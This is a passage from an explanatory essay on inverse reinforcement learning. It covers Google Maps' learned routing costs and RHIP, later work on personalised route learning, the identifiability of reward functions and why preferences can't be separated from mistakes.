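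Barnes and colleagues used de-identified trips, discarded those with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, and matched the remaining GPS traces to road segments. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million from other dates. The average driving trip was 9.7 kilometres long, took 13.3 minutes and passed through about 100 road segments.

A small neural network computes a reward for each road segment from features such as its length, surface, speed limit, road type and travel time predicted from past traffic. As in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, each segment also has its own adjustment to the reward, and these adjustments make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Training starts from the hand-tuned costs, with every adjustment at zero. A penalty on large adjustments keeps most of them at zero unless the trips support changing them.

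The main obstacle was computation. Maximum entropy requires solving the soft Bellman equations again at every training step, and the features of the world's road network alone don't fit in the processors' fast memory. Barnes and colleagues made the computation manageable in several ways.

First, the researchers divided the world into regions. Each region has its own reward function, trained only on trips in that region, so the functions can be trained in parallel. Machine learning researchers call this arrangement a sparse mixture of experts. A region can't be smaller than a metropolitan area, because the algorithm has to consider all the reasonable routes between the start and end of a trip. After training, they combined the regional rewards into a single map.

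Next, they compressed the network. The software stores the turns available from each segment in a row, and every row is as long as the junction with the most turns requires, so most rows are partly empty. The researchers split the junctions with the most turns into several simpler ones to shorten all the rows. They also merged each segment that has only one way out with the segment that follows, since the driver has nothing to decide there.

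On the test networks, these two changes cut the table's size by more than half and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on route quality. Merging segments adds up their features, which is exact if the reward is a weighted sum of features but only approximate if the reward is a neural network.

They also chose better starting values. The original maximum entropy algorithm starts with a value of minus infinity everywhere except at the destination. Information about the destination then spreads outwards by one segment per step, so the algorithm needs many steps for a long trip.

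The new version, which Barnes and colleagues call MaxEnt++, starts each segment at the value of the best path from there to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. This is always closer to the answer, because the soft value combines the best path with all the others. In the earlier example of two options worth −10 each, MaxEnt++ starts at −10, close to the soft value of −9.31. The better starting values made training 16 per cent faster with no loss of accuracy.

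The researchers tried solving a system of linear equations to find the trips that the model expects. This was faster on artificial street grids with up to about 10,000 junctions, but gave no benefit on larger ones. They also rejected the design that needed the least computation, which was to learn how to rank the five or so routes that Google Maps already offers. The route a person took often isn't among those five, so no ranking could have recommended it.

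### Planning a few streets ahead

The largest change was to the behavioural model. In Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), the traveller is noisily rational for the next H steps and then follows the single best path to the destination. Noisy steps are expensive to compute, while the best path is cheap. For each recorded trip, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the best path to the destination from every segment under the current rewards, and records the value of that path.
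2. It applies the soft Bellman equations H times, starting from those values.
3. For each segment on the recorded trip, it compares two ways of continuing to the destination. One begins with the turn that the traveller made, and the other with the turns that the model predicts. After the first turn both follow the model, with noisy choices until the H steps run out and the best path from there.
4. It changes the rewards to favour features that are more common in the first continuation than in the second.

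Three settings of H recover methods from the previous section.

| H | Assumption about the traveller | Classic method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always follows the best path | Maximum margin planning |
| 1 | Makes a noisy choice now, as if all later choices will be perfect | Bayesian IRL |
| ∞ | Makes noisy choices all the way | Maximum entropy |

For H = 0, the match also requires treating the margin by which the person's route must win as part of the reward.

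H determines how far ahead a fork can be and still affect the prediction. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two share a first road and then divide. With H = 1, the model predicts that half of drivers take the shared road. If the fork is at the end of the first segment, H = 2 raises the prediction to two-thirds, because the model then counts two routes there. With H = 10, a fork nine segments away still counts but one ten segments away doesn't. Two routes that differ only in the last hundred metres of a long trip therefore count as one at the start, which is more realistic than counting them separately, as maximum entropy does.

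Barnes and colleagues compared several values of H and found that 10 produced the most accurate routes, with training 70 per cent faster than for maximum entropy. Ten segments cover about a kilometre of road at the average segment length in the driving data, or somewhat more after merging.

They suggest that H = 10 is more accurate because people plan by considering all the nearby options and only roughly estimating what comes later. Barnes compares this to planning the next hour in detail and the next five years in outline. But the accuracies in this experiment differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, which is weak evidence about how people think. Maximum entropy was also the only one of these methods that could become unstable during training, so the shorter horizon may have been more accurate partly because it is easier to train.

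### Results

The researchers used nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Nottingham, to compare methods and choose settings. They then trained the best configuration on driving trips worldwide, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. Under the main measure, a recommended route counted as correct only if it matched the person's route exactly.

| Trips | Fastest route | Hand-tuned costs | Learned costs (RHIP) |
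|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Driving, test areas | 40.3% | 42.7% | 50.3% |
| Two-wheelers, test areas | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, exact matches for driving rose by 6.8 percentage points, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. For two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was about 24 per cent. Barnes describes both gains as global, but the paper by Barnes and colleagues reports that worldwide data on two-wheelers was unavailable, so the 24 per cent figure applies only to the test areas. For two-wheelers, the hand-tuned penalties had produced slightly fewer exact matches than travel time alone, although the recommended routes overlapped slightly more with the ones riders took.

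The gains for driving also varied greatly from place to place, from 3 per cent in Sydney to 43 per cent in Kyoto.

A route that differs by one side street is not an exact match, so the researchers also measured overlap, the proportion of all segments in either route that appear in both. The average overlap for driving worldwide rose from 69.1 to 72.1 per cent, so some of the new exact matches were probably trips on which the old recommendation was already nearly right.

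RHIP itself contributed very little to these gains. Barnes and colleagues report that it beat the next-best IRL method by 0.4 per cent for driving and 0.2 per cent for two-wheelers. For driving in the test areas, RHIP matched 50.30 per cent of trips, while the next-best method, maximum entropy with the same kind of reward function, matched 50.07 per cent. Maximum entropy, which dates from 2008, achieved about 97 per cent of the improvement over hand-tuned costs once the researchers could run it at this scale.

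Even this small margin could be due to chance. The p-values were 0.051 for driving and 0.122 for two-wheelers, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. Barnes and colleagues nevertheless call both results significant. They argue, reasonably, that their test is conservative because it ignores that both methods were tested on the same trips. They found no significant difference in overlap, and RHIP's speed is a stronger argument for using it.

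### Route learning since 2024

The Google Maps model uses the same reward function for everyone in a region, so it can't route the commuter who loves the river differently from a neighbour who doesn't. Barnes and colleagues suggest personalisation as a possible next step, and some recent work attempts it.

Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, train a neural network to give each road a weight based on facts about the driver, the trip and the traffic. A higher weight means the road seems less attractive to that driver on that trip. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight, and training adjusts the network until this route matches the one the driver took. A small change in the weights usually leaves the route the same, but at some point it switches abruptly,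 so ordinary gradients are useless for training. The researchers instead approximate a gradient by running the shortest-path algorithm repeatedly.

Unlike Barnes and colleagues, Kim and colleagues put the randomness in the driver's perception of the routes. How good each route seems varies at random, and the driver always chooses the one that seems best. Kim and colleagues report that their method reproduces routes better than the existing models they compared it with.

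However, many sets of costs produce the same shortest path, so the method includes a penalty that keeps the estimates close to average travel times. The penalty makes the estimates plausible, but it isn't evidence that they match the driver's own costs. A perceived cost also combines what a driver wants with what the driver believes, so on its own it can't distinguish a commuter who loves the view from one who overestimates the traffic jams on other routes.

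Other recent methods learn costs that many people share. Kim and colleagues describe two of them. Sun and Arslan (2025) adjust road costs until a route planner for delivery vans reproduces tours known to be good. Rosenblad and colleagues (2026) estimate preferences from the proportion of trips that use each road. Their method predicts traffic flow on every road and handles overlapping routes better than recursive logit does, but it doesn't predict which route a given driver will take.

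In a review covering work up to August 2026, Tran and colleagues find good evidence that such methods can plan on large networks and learn how rewards vary with circumstances. They find much less evidence about how the methods perform after a real change, such as a new toll or road closure, or when researchers apply a reward function to a different network. Learned preferences should be more useful than copied behaviour in these cases.

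It is unclear how far Google Maps relies on the learned rewards today. Barnes and colleagues report that they applied their model in Google Maps, and Barnes says it improved results for users in live experiments against the existing system, but gives no figures. *Introducing Mobility AI* (Arora and Kuznetsov, 2025) describes Google's later transport research, including the models of energy use behind fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, but does not mention inverse reinforcement learning.

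Google still routes people by assigning costs to roads. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe an experiment in ten large US cities in which Google changed the costs of about 100 congested road segments per city. For six months, it alternated between days with the changed costs and days with the normal ones. The change altered the recommended route on fewer than 2 per cent of trips, and speeds on the targeted segments rose by about 2 per cent. The diverted drivers got routes with similar travel times, but Google diverted them to reduce congestion for everyone, not to suit their own preferences. Arora and Kreidieh don't mention inverse reinforcement learning either.

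## What can behaviour reveal about someone who chooses rationally?

Even with unlimited data and a correct behavioural model, an observer can't recover a person's reward function exactly, because several reward functions always fit the same behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) distinguish this problem from the statistical problem of estimating probabilities from limited data. If a person keeps returning to every state and sometimes tries every action, the observer can estimate those probabilities by counting. With enough observations, the share of visits on which a driver turns left at a junction approaches the true probability, and so does the share of ring-road trips that end in a traffic jam.

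A reward function is identifiable if data that the observer could in principle collect would determine it uniquely. To see how close an ideal observer can get to determining the reward function, suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the noise scale, and that the person chooses in the way the model assumes. Real observers have a harder problem because they don't know how rational a person is.

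### Reward functions that fit the same behaviour

The simplest reward function that fits any behaviour gives zero to everything, which makes every choice optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no experiment can rule this function out for someone who always chooses optimally. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would misjudge some people who do have preferences, because an indifferent person could act exactly as they do. By contrast, a noisily rational person would choose at random if they had no preferences, so a lopsided record of choices rules the all-zero function out.

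The units of reward are also arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to every reward, doesn't change the choices of someone who chooses optimally. In Amin and Singh's example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 describe the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They prove that when rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one can be turned into the other by these two operations.

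Rescaling someone's preferences doesn't change what a machine should do for that person, but it does affect comparisons between people. An observer can't tell from route choices that one driver minds a detour twice as much as another. Noisy choices reveal the scale of preferences only relative to the noise, so an observer who assumes a noise scale has also assumed the units in which preferences are measured.

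Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which choice is best only if the person receives it at every step forever. A car trip ends, so a constant added to every road segment, such as the 1.4-second penalty in the Pittsburgh taxi study, can change which route is best.

Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. Give each place s on the map an arbitrary number h(s), called its potential. Then change the reward of every road by adding the potential of the place where it ends and subtracting the potential of the place where it starts:

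r′(s → s′) = r(s → s′) + h(s′) − h(s)

On a route from o to d through x, the total change is

[h(x) − h(o)] + [h(d) − h(x)] = h(d) − h(o)

The potential of x cancels, as does every intermediate potential on a longer route. All routes between o and d therefore shift by the same amount, so the comparison between them does not change.

Suppose the two roads on the route through x have rewards of −2 and −3, and the two roads on a route through y have rewards of −4 and −1. Both routes total −5, so a noisily rational driver uses each of them half the time. Setting h(x) to 2 and every other potential to 0 raises the reward of the road from o to x from −2 to 0 and lowers the reward of the road from x to d from −3 to −5. The total is still −5, so the driver still splits evenly. These choices therefore can't show whether the driver moderately dislikes both roads through x, or doesn't mind the first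 and strongly dislikes the second. Recording trips to other destinations wouldn't help, because the potentials change the total of every route between the same two places by the same amount.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) explains shaping as raising the reward in one period and lowering it in the next. It works like a loan that the driver receives on entering x and repays on leaving. If the driver discounts the future, the loan carries interest, and the reward for moving from s to s′ changes by γh(s′) − h(s). Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and h is 2 at x and 0 elsewhere. The driver then receives 1.8 on entering x and repays 2 one step later, which is worth 1.8 at the time of entry.

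Rewards are also ambiguous when the same action can have different outcomes. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on where an action happens to lead, and show that only the average affects behaviour. Suppose the commuter's ring road is clear on 80 per cent of mornings. A reward of −6 for taking it every morning produces the same behaviour as a reward of −4 on clear mornings and −14 on the others, because (0.8 × −4) + (0.2 × −14) = −6. Skalse and Abate call replacing one of these rewards with the other S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

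A policy contains too few numbers to determine a reward function. If there are |S| states with |A| actions in each, a reward function consists of |S||A| numbers. A policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The shortfall is |S|, or one number for each state. At a junction with three exits, for example, the observer wants three rewards but has only two free probabilities to work from.

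Cao and colleagues show what the missing numbers are. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function both gives the person those values and produces the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Any v is consistent with the observed behaviour. A person may take an action for its own sake or because of where it leads, and the choice probabilities reflect only the combined effect of these two reasons.

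### What noisy choices add

None of this matters much while the environment stays the same. Let J(π) be the discounted total reward that a policy π earns on average. Skalse and Abate consider two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, that produce the same noisily rational behaviour, under either the Boltzmann-rational or the maximum-causal-entropy model. They prove that the two functions rank all policies in the same order:

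J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π′) exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π′), for all policies π and π′

This is because two such functions can differ only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Redistribution leaves J unchanged, and shaping shifts J by the same amount for every policy.

Someone who always chooses optimally reveals less. If R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions in every state, the guarantee is only that

π is optimal under R₁ exactly when π is optimal under R₂

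A rational person's behaviour doesn't reveal how they rank the policies they didn't choose, except in special cases such as a single state with two actions. A machine that can carry out the person's best policy doesn't need this ranking. But a delivery robot might need it if the best policy uses the motorway and the robot isn't allowed there, because it then has to find the best of the policies the person would have rejected.

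Even the weaker guarantee holds only if the person uses all of their optimal actions. A perfect driver might find the routes through x and y equally good and always take x out of habit. The observer would then have no evidence that y is just as good.

Mistakes are informative because people make small ones more often than large ones. Suppose a driver takes route A on 80 per cent of trips, B on 18 per cent and C on 2 per cent. With σ = 1, B is worse than A by ln(80/18), or about 1.5, and C is worse than A by ln(80/2), or about 3.7. The observer can also work out that always taking B is better than tossing a coin between A and C, which is about 1.8 worse than A on average. If the driver never erred, they would take A every time, and the observer would learn only that A is at least as good as the others. A noisy driver also tries every road eventually, so the observer sees where each one leads.

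This precision comes entirely from the assumed noise formula, so the calculated gaps between routes would be wrong if the driver's errors followed a different rule.

### When the environment changes

The guarantee covers only the environment in which the observer watched the person. The simplest estimate of a reward function shows why. Setting every v(s) to zero in Cao and colleagues' formula gives

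r(s, a) = σ ln π(a | s)

so the reward of an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, multiplied by the noise scale. Rawat and Rust use this estimate as a warning. It always fits the observed behaviour perfectly, and the observer can compute it without knowing where any of the roads lead. But it credits each action with everything the person expected to follow from it. It is the extreme case of potential shaping, in which the driver receives the whole value of the future in advance.

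Suppose the city opens a one-way link from x to y, and the observer knows that its reward to the driver is 0. The driver can now go from o to x to y to d, for a total reward of −2 + 0 − 1 = −3. The table compares the driver's true rewards with two alternatives that fit the old behaviour equally well, using the maximum entropy model with σ = 1.

| | True rewards | Shaped, with h(x) = 2 | Log of choice probability |
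|---|---|---|---|
| Road from o to x | −2 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Road from x to d | −3 | −5 | 0 |
| Road from o to y | −4 | −4 | −0.69 |
| Road from y to d | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Trips through x before the link opens | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trips using the link after it opens | 79% | 96% | 33% |

Under the logarithmic estimate, the new route is no better than the old ones, while the shaped function exaggerates its advantage. The shaped function would have given the right answer if the observer had also changed the link's reward by h(y) − h(x), which is −2. But an observer who knows the link's reward is zero has no reason to change it.

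Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition probabilities change at all, some reward functions that fit the same behaviour in the old environment will have different best policies in the new one. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the person's actions don't affect where they end up.

Skalse and Abate also define a distance between reward functions, from 0 to 1, which is small exactly when the worst possible regret from confusing the two is small. Regret is the value a person loses when a machine follows some policy instead of the best one. After a change in either the transition probabilities or the discount factor, reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be at distance 1 from each other.

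A small change in the odds of a tailback can lead two drivers who have always behaved identically to choose different roads. Suppose one driver cares only about time, while the other gets a reward of 55 for finding the ring road clear and −250 for running into a tailback. Until now, tailbacks have formed on the ring road on 20 per cent of mornings. At that rate the second driver's rewards average −6, the same as the first driver's, so the two have made the same choices. If the rate rises to 21 per cent, the ring road is still much better for the first driver, at about −11.5 against −14.5 for the river road. But the second driver's average falls to −9.05, which lowers the ring road's total value to about −14.54, so the second driver should switch to the river road.

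Such a driver is implausible. The theorem covers the worst case over all possible reward functions, including absurd ones, so it rules out a guarantee against errors of this size but doesn't show that they are likely.

The loan and its repayment no longer cancel out if the discount factor changes. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9 and h(x) is 100. The driver receives 90 on entering x and repays 100 a step later, which is worth 90 at the time of entry. If a machine plans with a discount factor of 0.95 instead, the repayment is worth 95, and the route through x looks worse by 5 for no real reason. This could easily happen, because there may be good reason for a system that acts on someone's behalf to plan further ahead than they do.

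An observer who can rule out implausible reward functions recovers part of the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest choosing a set that is likely to contain the person's true reward function, such as all simple functions or all functions that are zero almost everywhere. If the algorithm always picks from this set, any property shared by every function in the set also holds for the true one, with at least the probability that the set contains it.

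Restricting what the reward can depend on also helps, but only partly. If it can depend only on the state and the action, taking the ring road must have the same reward whether or not there is a tailback, which excludes the driver with rewards of 55 and −250. But shaping is still possible in a modified form that adds the discounted average potential of the next state and subtracts the potential of the current one.

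For example, giving the tailback a potential of 10 raises the reward for taking the ring road from −6 to −4.2 and lowers the reward for driving through the tailback from −14 to −24. At the old frequency of tailbacks, the ring road's total value is still −11.4. If tailbacks start forming on half of all mornings, its true value falls to −14.1, and the commuter should still take it. Under the shaped function its value is −16.8, so a commuter using that function would switch to the river road.

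Assuming that only a single transition has any reward would exclude shaping altogether, but this is unrealistic for a driver. It is more realistic to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward function becomes easier to identify as the number of features falls. For instance, if minutes are the only feature, no weight can make one two-minute road worth 0 and another worth −2. Such restrictions help only when the person's real reward function satisfies them, and we can't confirm this from the old behaviour, because functions that violate them fit it just as well.

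### Watching people in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to change the environment and watch again. Once the link is open, a driver who reaches x has two ways to continue. With the true rewards, the driver takes the link about 88 per cent of the time. The logarithm of those odds is 2, so the road from x to d must be worse than the road from y to d by 2. Under the shaped function the difference would be 4, and under the logarithmic estimate it would be 0, so the observer can now reject both. Some ambiguity remains, because making both roads into d worse and both roads out of o better by the same amount would not change the driver's behaviour.

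In Amin and Singh's analysis, no experiment can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, or distinguish a person's reward function from a version that has been rescaled or shifted by a constant. They prove that an observer who can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a few experiments to remove all other ambiguity. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is nearly optimal. Their results assume that the person always chooses optimally and that rewards depend only on the state.

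This approach requires control over the environment. Amin and Singh's examples are a psychologist who rearranges a maze for a mouse and a researcher who asks a driver to cross different terrains. The developers of an app that records commuters have to wait for the city to open a road, and then assume that the commuters know about the new road and that their preferences haven't changed.

Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two environments are enough for noisily rational people. Suppose two people share a reward function but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. The earlier formula expresses the reward function in terms of the first person's policy and unknown values v₁, and also in terms of the second person's policy and unknown values v₂. Both expressions must agree:

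σ ln π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) = σ ln π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

Each state-action pair gives one equation, so there are |S||A| equations for 2|S| unknowns. If the actions' effects vary enough, these equations determine the reward function up to an additive constant.

This method requires the observer to already know that the two people want the same thing. Watching one person in two environments avoids that assumption. But if the environments are very similar, the equations are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the rewards. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that their solution is not very sensitive to such errors. Using more different environments helps reduce this sensitivity but makes it less certain that the person's preferences stayed the same.

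A known deadline can take the place of a second environment. After the last step, only the final payoff remains. If the observer knows that payoff, the person's choices on the last step show how the immediate rewards of the available actions compare. Choices on earlier steps then show how the states compare. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies an unchanging reward function up to a constant, provided that the person can reach every state and divide their time among the states in enough different ways. The observer needs many complete runs up to the deadline rather than a single long record.

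Rolland and colleagues turn the condition for two environments into a test that a computer can run. The observer puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns. The test extends to any number of people, whom Rolland and colleagues call experts. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, so they also provide a version for approximate probabilities.

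They also find that no number of experts is enough when the state includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. A driver may love or hate rain, but no choice of route changes whether it rains, so a reward for rain itself never affects the driver's behaviour. The observer can learn that the driver avoids steep roads in the rain, but not whether the driver would prefer a dry day.

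An app can't change the weather any more than a driver can, so it has no use for the driver's preferences about it. But a government can change some things that one driver can't, and drivers' preferences about those things would matter to whoever makes the decision. For example, a driver's route choices don't show how much they would value a city with less traffic overall, even if those choices show how far the driver will go to avoid a tailback.

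Some tasks don't require identifying the whole reward function. Rolland and colleagues give a condition under which any reward function that fits the behaviour of two experts also yields the best policy in a third environment, even if that reward function differs from the experts' own.

### Fixing one reward in advance

Economists often fill the gap by assuming that the observer knows the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. This supplies the |S| missing numbers. The known rewards and the probability of the anchor action in each state determine the value of every state, and the log odds then give the rewards of all the other actions. In the study of serial fiction, the anchor action was quitting, which had a reward of zero.

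Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". The model fits the observed behaviour perfectly whether or not the anchor is right, so the data cannot reveal a wrong anchor. In the road network, setting the rewards of the two roads into d to zero gives the same prediction as the logarithmic estimate, that drivers will use the new link on 33 per cent of trips. They will actually use it on 79 per cent.

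A reward of zero is more believable for quitting a story than for driving down a road. But a reader who quits presumably does something else with the evening, and the value of that may vary from day to day. Rawat and Rust also describe an alternative from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in which the observer knows some policy whose average reward is zero in every state. The observer doesn't need to know the exact reward of any single action, but still has to learn about the policy from a source other than the person's choices.

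### Reporting every reward function that fits

An observer who doesn't want to make such assumptions can report every reward function compatible with the behaviour. For the commuter who always takes the river road, the observer would report that the view is worth at least 3.1 minutes. If people choose optimally, these reward functions are the solutions of Ng and Russell's linear inequalities, and new experiments can only shrink the set.

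However, the set may be too large to be useful. Suppose the observer knows that the routes through x and y are each worth −5 in total, and that no road has a positive reward. The predicted share of trips using the new link could still be anything from 0.3 to 98.7 per cent.

Some questions have the same answer for every reward function in the set. Suppose that instead of building the link, the city introduces a toll on the road from x to d that lowers its reward by 1. The total for that route falls to −6 while the other stays at −5, so the driver now goes through x on 27 per cent of trips. The toll also lowers the value of the driver's trip by 0.38. The shaped function and the logarithmic estimate both give these same two figures. The potentials still cancel because the toll changes one reward by a known amount and doesn't change where any road leads.

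Rawat and Rust report more general results from Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026). Some predictions about behaviour and welfare in changed circumstances are the same for all the compatible reward functions, while others depend on the assumption that the observer used to choose among them. An observer can therefore check whether the answer to a particular question depends on that assumption before trying to identify the whole reward function. The answers to some of the most interesting questions, such as what people will do when a new road opens, may depend on it.

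If the answer varies across the set, the observer may still be able to put limits on it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives such limits for AI agents, although the unknown there is what the agent believes. The observer sees the agent's decisions and the utility they produce. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watches it, but the observer doesn't know what the agent would expect in other environments.

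In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the question is which it would prefer for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In the original environment, 40 per cent of patients already had this blood pressure. The new treatment worked for all of them and the old treatment for half, which contributes 0.2 to the new treatment's average advantage across all patients. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent would respond at that blood pressure. The AI could expect only the new treatment to work for them, or only the old one, so the overall advantage it expects from the new treatment could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8.

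An observer who knows exactly what this agent is trying to achieve still can't predict which treatment it will choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better under every set of beliefs that fits the data. The observer is more likely to be able to do this when the new conditions were already common in the original environment. If 90 per cent of the patients had already had that blood pressure, the unseen cases could shift the comparison by at most 0.1 in either direction.

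## Can a person's preferences be told apart from their mistakes?

The driver with two regular trips seemed to dislike each turn as much as five extra minutes of driving. That conclusion assumed that the driver knows how long each route takes. A driver who cares only about time, but wrongly believes that each turn adds five minutes, would choose the same routes.

| Trip | Route | Actual minutes | Turns | Minutes the driver expects | Share of trips |
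|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 3 | 35 | 20% |
| 1 | B | 24 | 0 | 24 | 80% |
| 2 | C | 30 | 1 | 35 | 50% |
| 2 | D | 25 | 2 | 35 | 50% |

A well-informed driver who finds each turn as unpleasant as five minutes of driving would rate each route exactly as the driver with the false belief does. The two drivers therefore make the same choices on any trip where the routes differ only in minutes and turns. But on trip 1, the driver who dislikes turns should take B, while the mistaken driver should take A, which is four minutes faster.

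If the app guesses wrong, route A leaves a driver who dislikes turns worse off by the equivalent of 11 extra minutes, while route B leaves a mistaken driver worse off by only 4. To keep the expected loss low, the app should therefore recommend B unless the driver is at least 73 per cent likely to hold the false belief. The app can't work out that probability from the record of trips, because both explanations predict the record equally well. On trip 2 it can recommend D without knowing the probability, because D is five minutes faster than C and a driver who dislikes turns finds the two equally good.

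Mixtures of the two explanations fit equally well. A driver might dislike each turn as much as two extra minutes of driving and also believe it adds three minutes to the trip. Any combination that adds up to five minutes per turn produces the same choices. Route A is better whenever the dislike is worth less than 80 seconds per turn.

Rawat and Rust state that choices alone don't determine both what people want and what they believe their actions will lead to. In a model with ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 free numbers, while beliefs about where each action leads contain 270. Economists usually deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, known as rational expectations, which rules out false beliefs before anyone looks at the data. Tran and colleagues warn that when a model of route choice leaves something out, the learned reward function can reflect travellers'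 beliefs and constraints.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

People also make mistakes for reasons other than false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer could work out what a person wants without knowing anything about how rational that person is.

They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns. One is the reward function R, with values between −1 and 1. The other is the behavioural model p, which they call a planner and which contains all of the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if the model turns that reward function into that policy:

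p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy. The observer can therefore already predict every action, so further watching would add nothing. The observer must still choose among the compatible pairs.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some behavioural model makes the two compatible. To prove it, choose the model that returns π whatever the reward function is. Even a perfect record of someone's behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function on its own.

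Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the same objection to inverse reinforcement learning, which treats facts about what people do as a specification of what a machine should do. In the two-trip example, the assumption that the driver knows the travel times links what the driver does to what a machine should do.

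The theorem has a consequence for anyone who has to act. Whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible. To see why, let M be the largest regret, which a machine incurs by following the worst policy for some reward function R. The reward function −R is also allowed, and the best policy for −R is the worst one for R. So for any policy π,

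Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = M

and at least one of the two regrets is M/2 or more. If A might be 11 minutes better than B or 11 minutes worse, an app that always picks the same route risks losing 11 minutes. Tossing a coin loses 5.5 on average in either case, and no policy has a lower worst case than that.

This bound means that an observer can't rule out a large loss, but it doesn't show that one is likely. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted rewards. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer advised them to emphasise this theorem less and their result about simplicity more.

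### Absurd explanations that are also simple

The behavioural model in the proof is absurd because it describes a person whose wants have no effect on what they do. Scientists often reject absurd theories that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule fails here because some absurd explanations of behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be.

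Suppose for simplicity that the driver takes B every time on trip 1. Four pairs that explain this perfectly are:

| Pair | How the driver chooses | What the driver wants | Route that serves the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Takes B whatever the rewards are | Nothing | Either |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do what the driver in fact does | B |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid what the driver in fact does | A |
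| Negated | Takes the worst route | Long trips with many turns | A |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The reward function in the greedy pair gives 1 to the action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs. The logarithmic estimate from the previous section, which rewards each action according to how often the person takes it, is a noisy version of the greedy pair.

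The greedy pair describes someone who is perfectly rational at every moment. In a talk about the paper, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to do the same. A machine that relied on such an explanation could never correct the driver's mistakes, because it would treat every action as rational.

Anyone can build a negated pair from a sensible one by reversing both parts. If p is a behavioural model, −p is the model that treats R as p would treat −R. The two minus signs cancel:

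(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The result is a driver who prefers long, winding trips but consistently fails to take them. A machine acting on this conclusion would look for the slowest route with the most turns.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann define "simple" using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A short loop can print a million nines, so they have low complexity. A million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain all of them.

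Suppose the shortest program for the driver's whole policy is a million bits long, and computing a policy from a pair takes 100 bits of extra code. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, since a shorter pair plus the extra code would give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. If another 100 bits are enough to turn the policy into the greedy pair, that pair needs at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is at most 200 bits longer than the simplest compatible pair. The same reasoning applies to the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs. A negated pair is about as complex as the original because it only adds two minus signs.

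Armstrong and Mindermann's proof of these statements depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language that writes the sensible pair as the single character 0 and needs billions of characters for every other pair. The complexities that two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The proof therefore assumes a language in which the few operations that build the pairs add at most c bits. Ordinary languages seem to meet this condition with a modest c, since picking the action with the highest reward, for instance, needs only a short loop.

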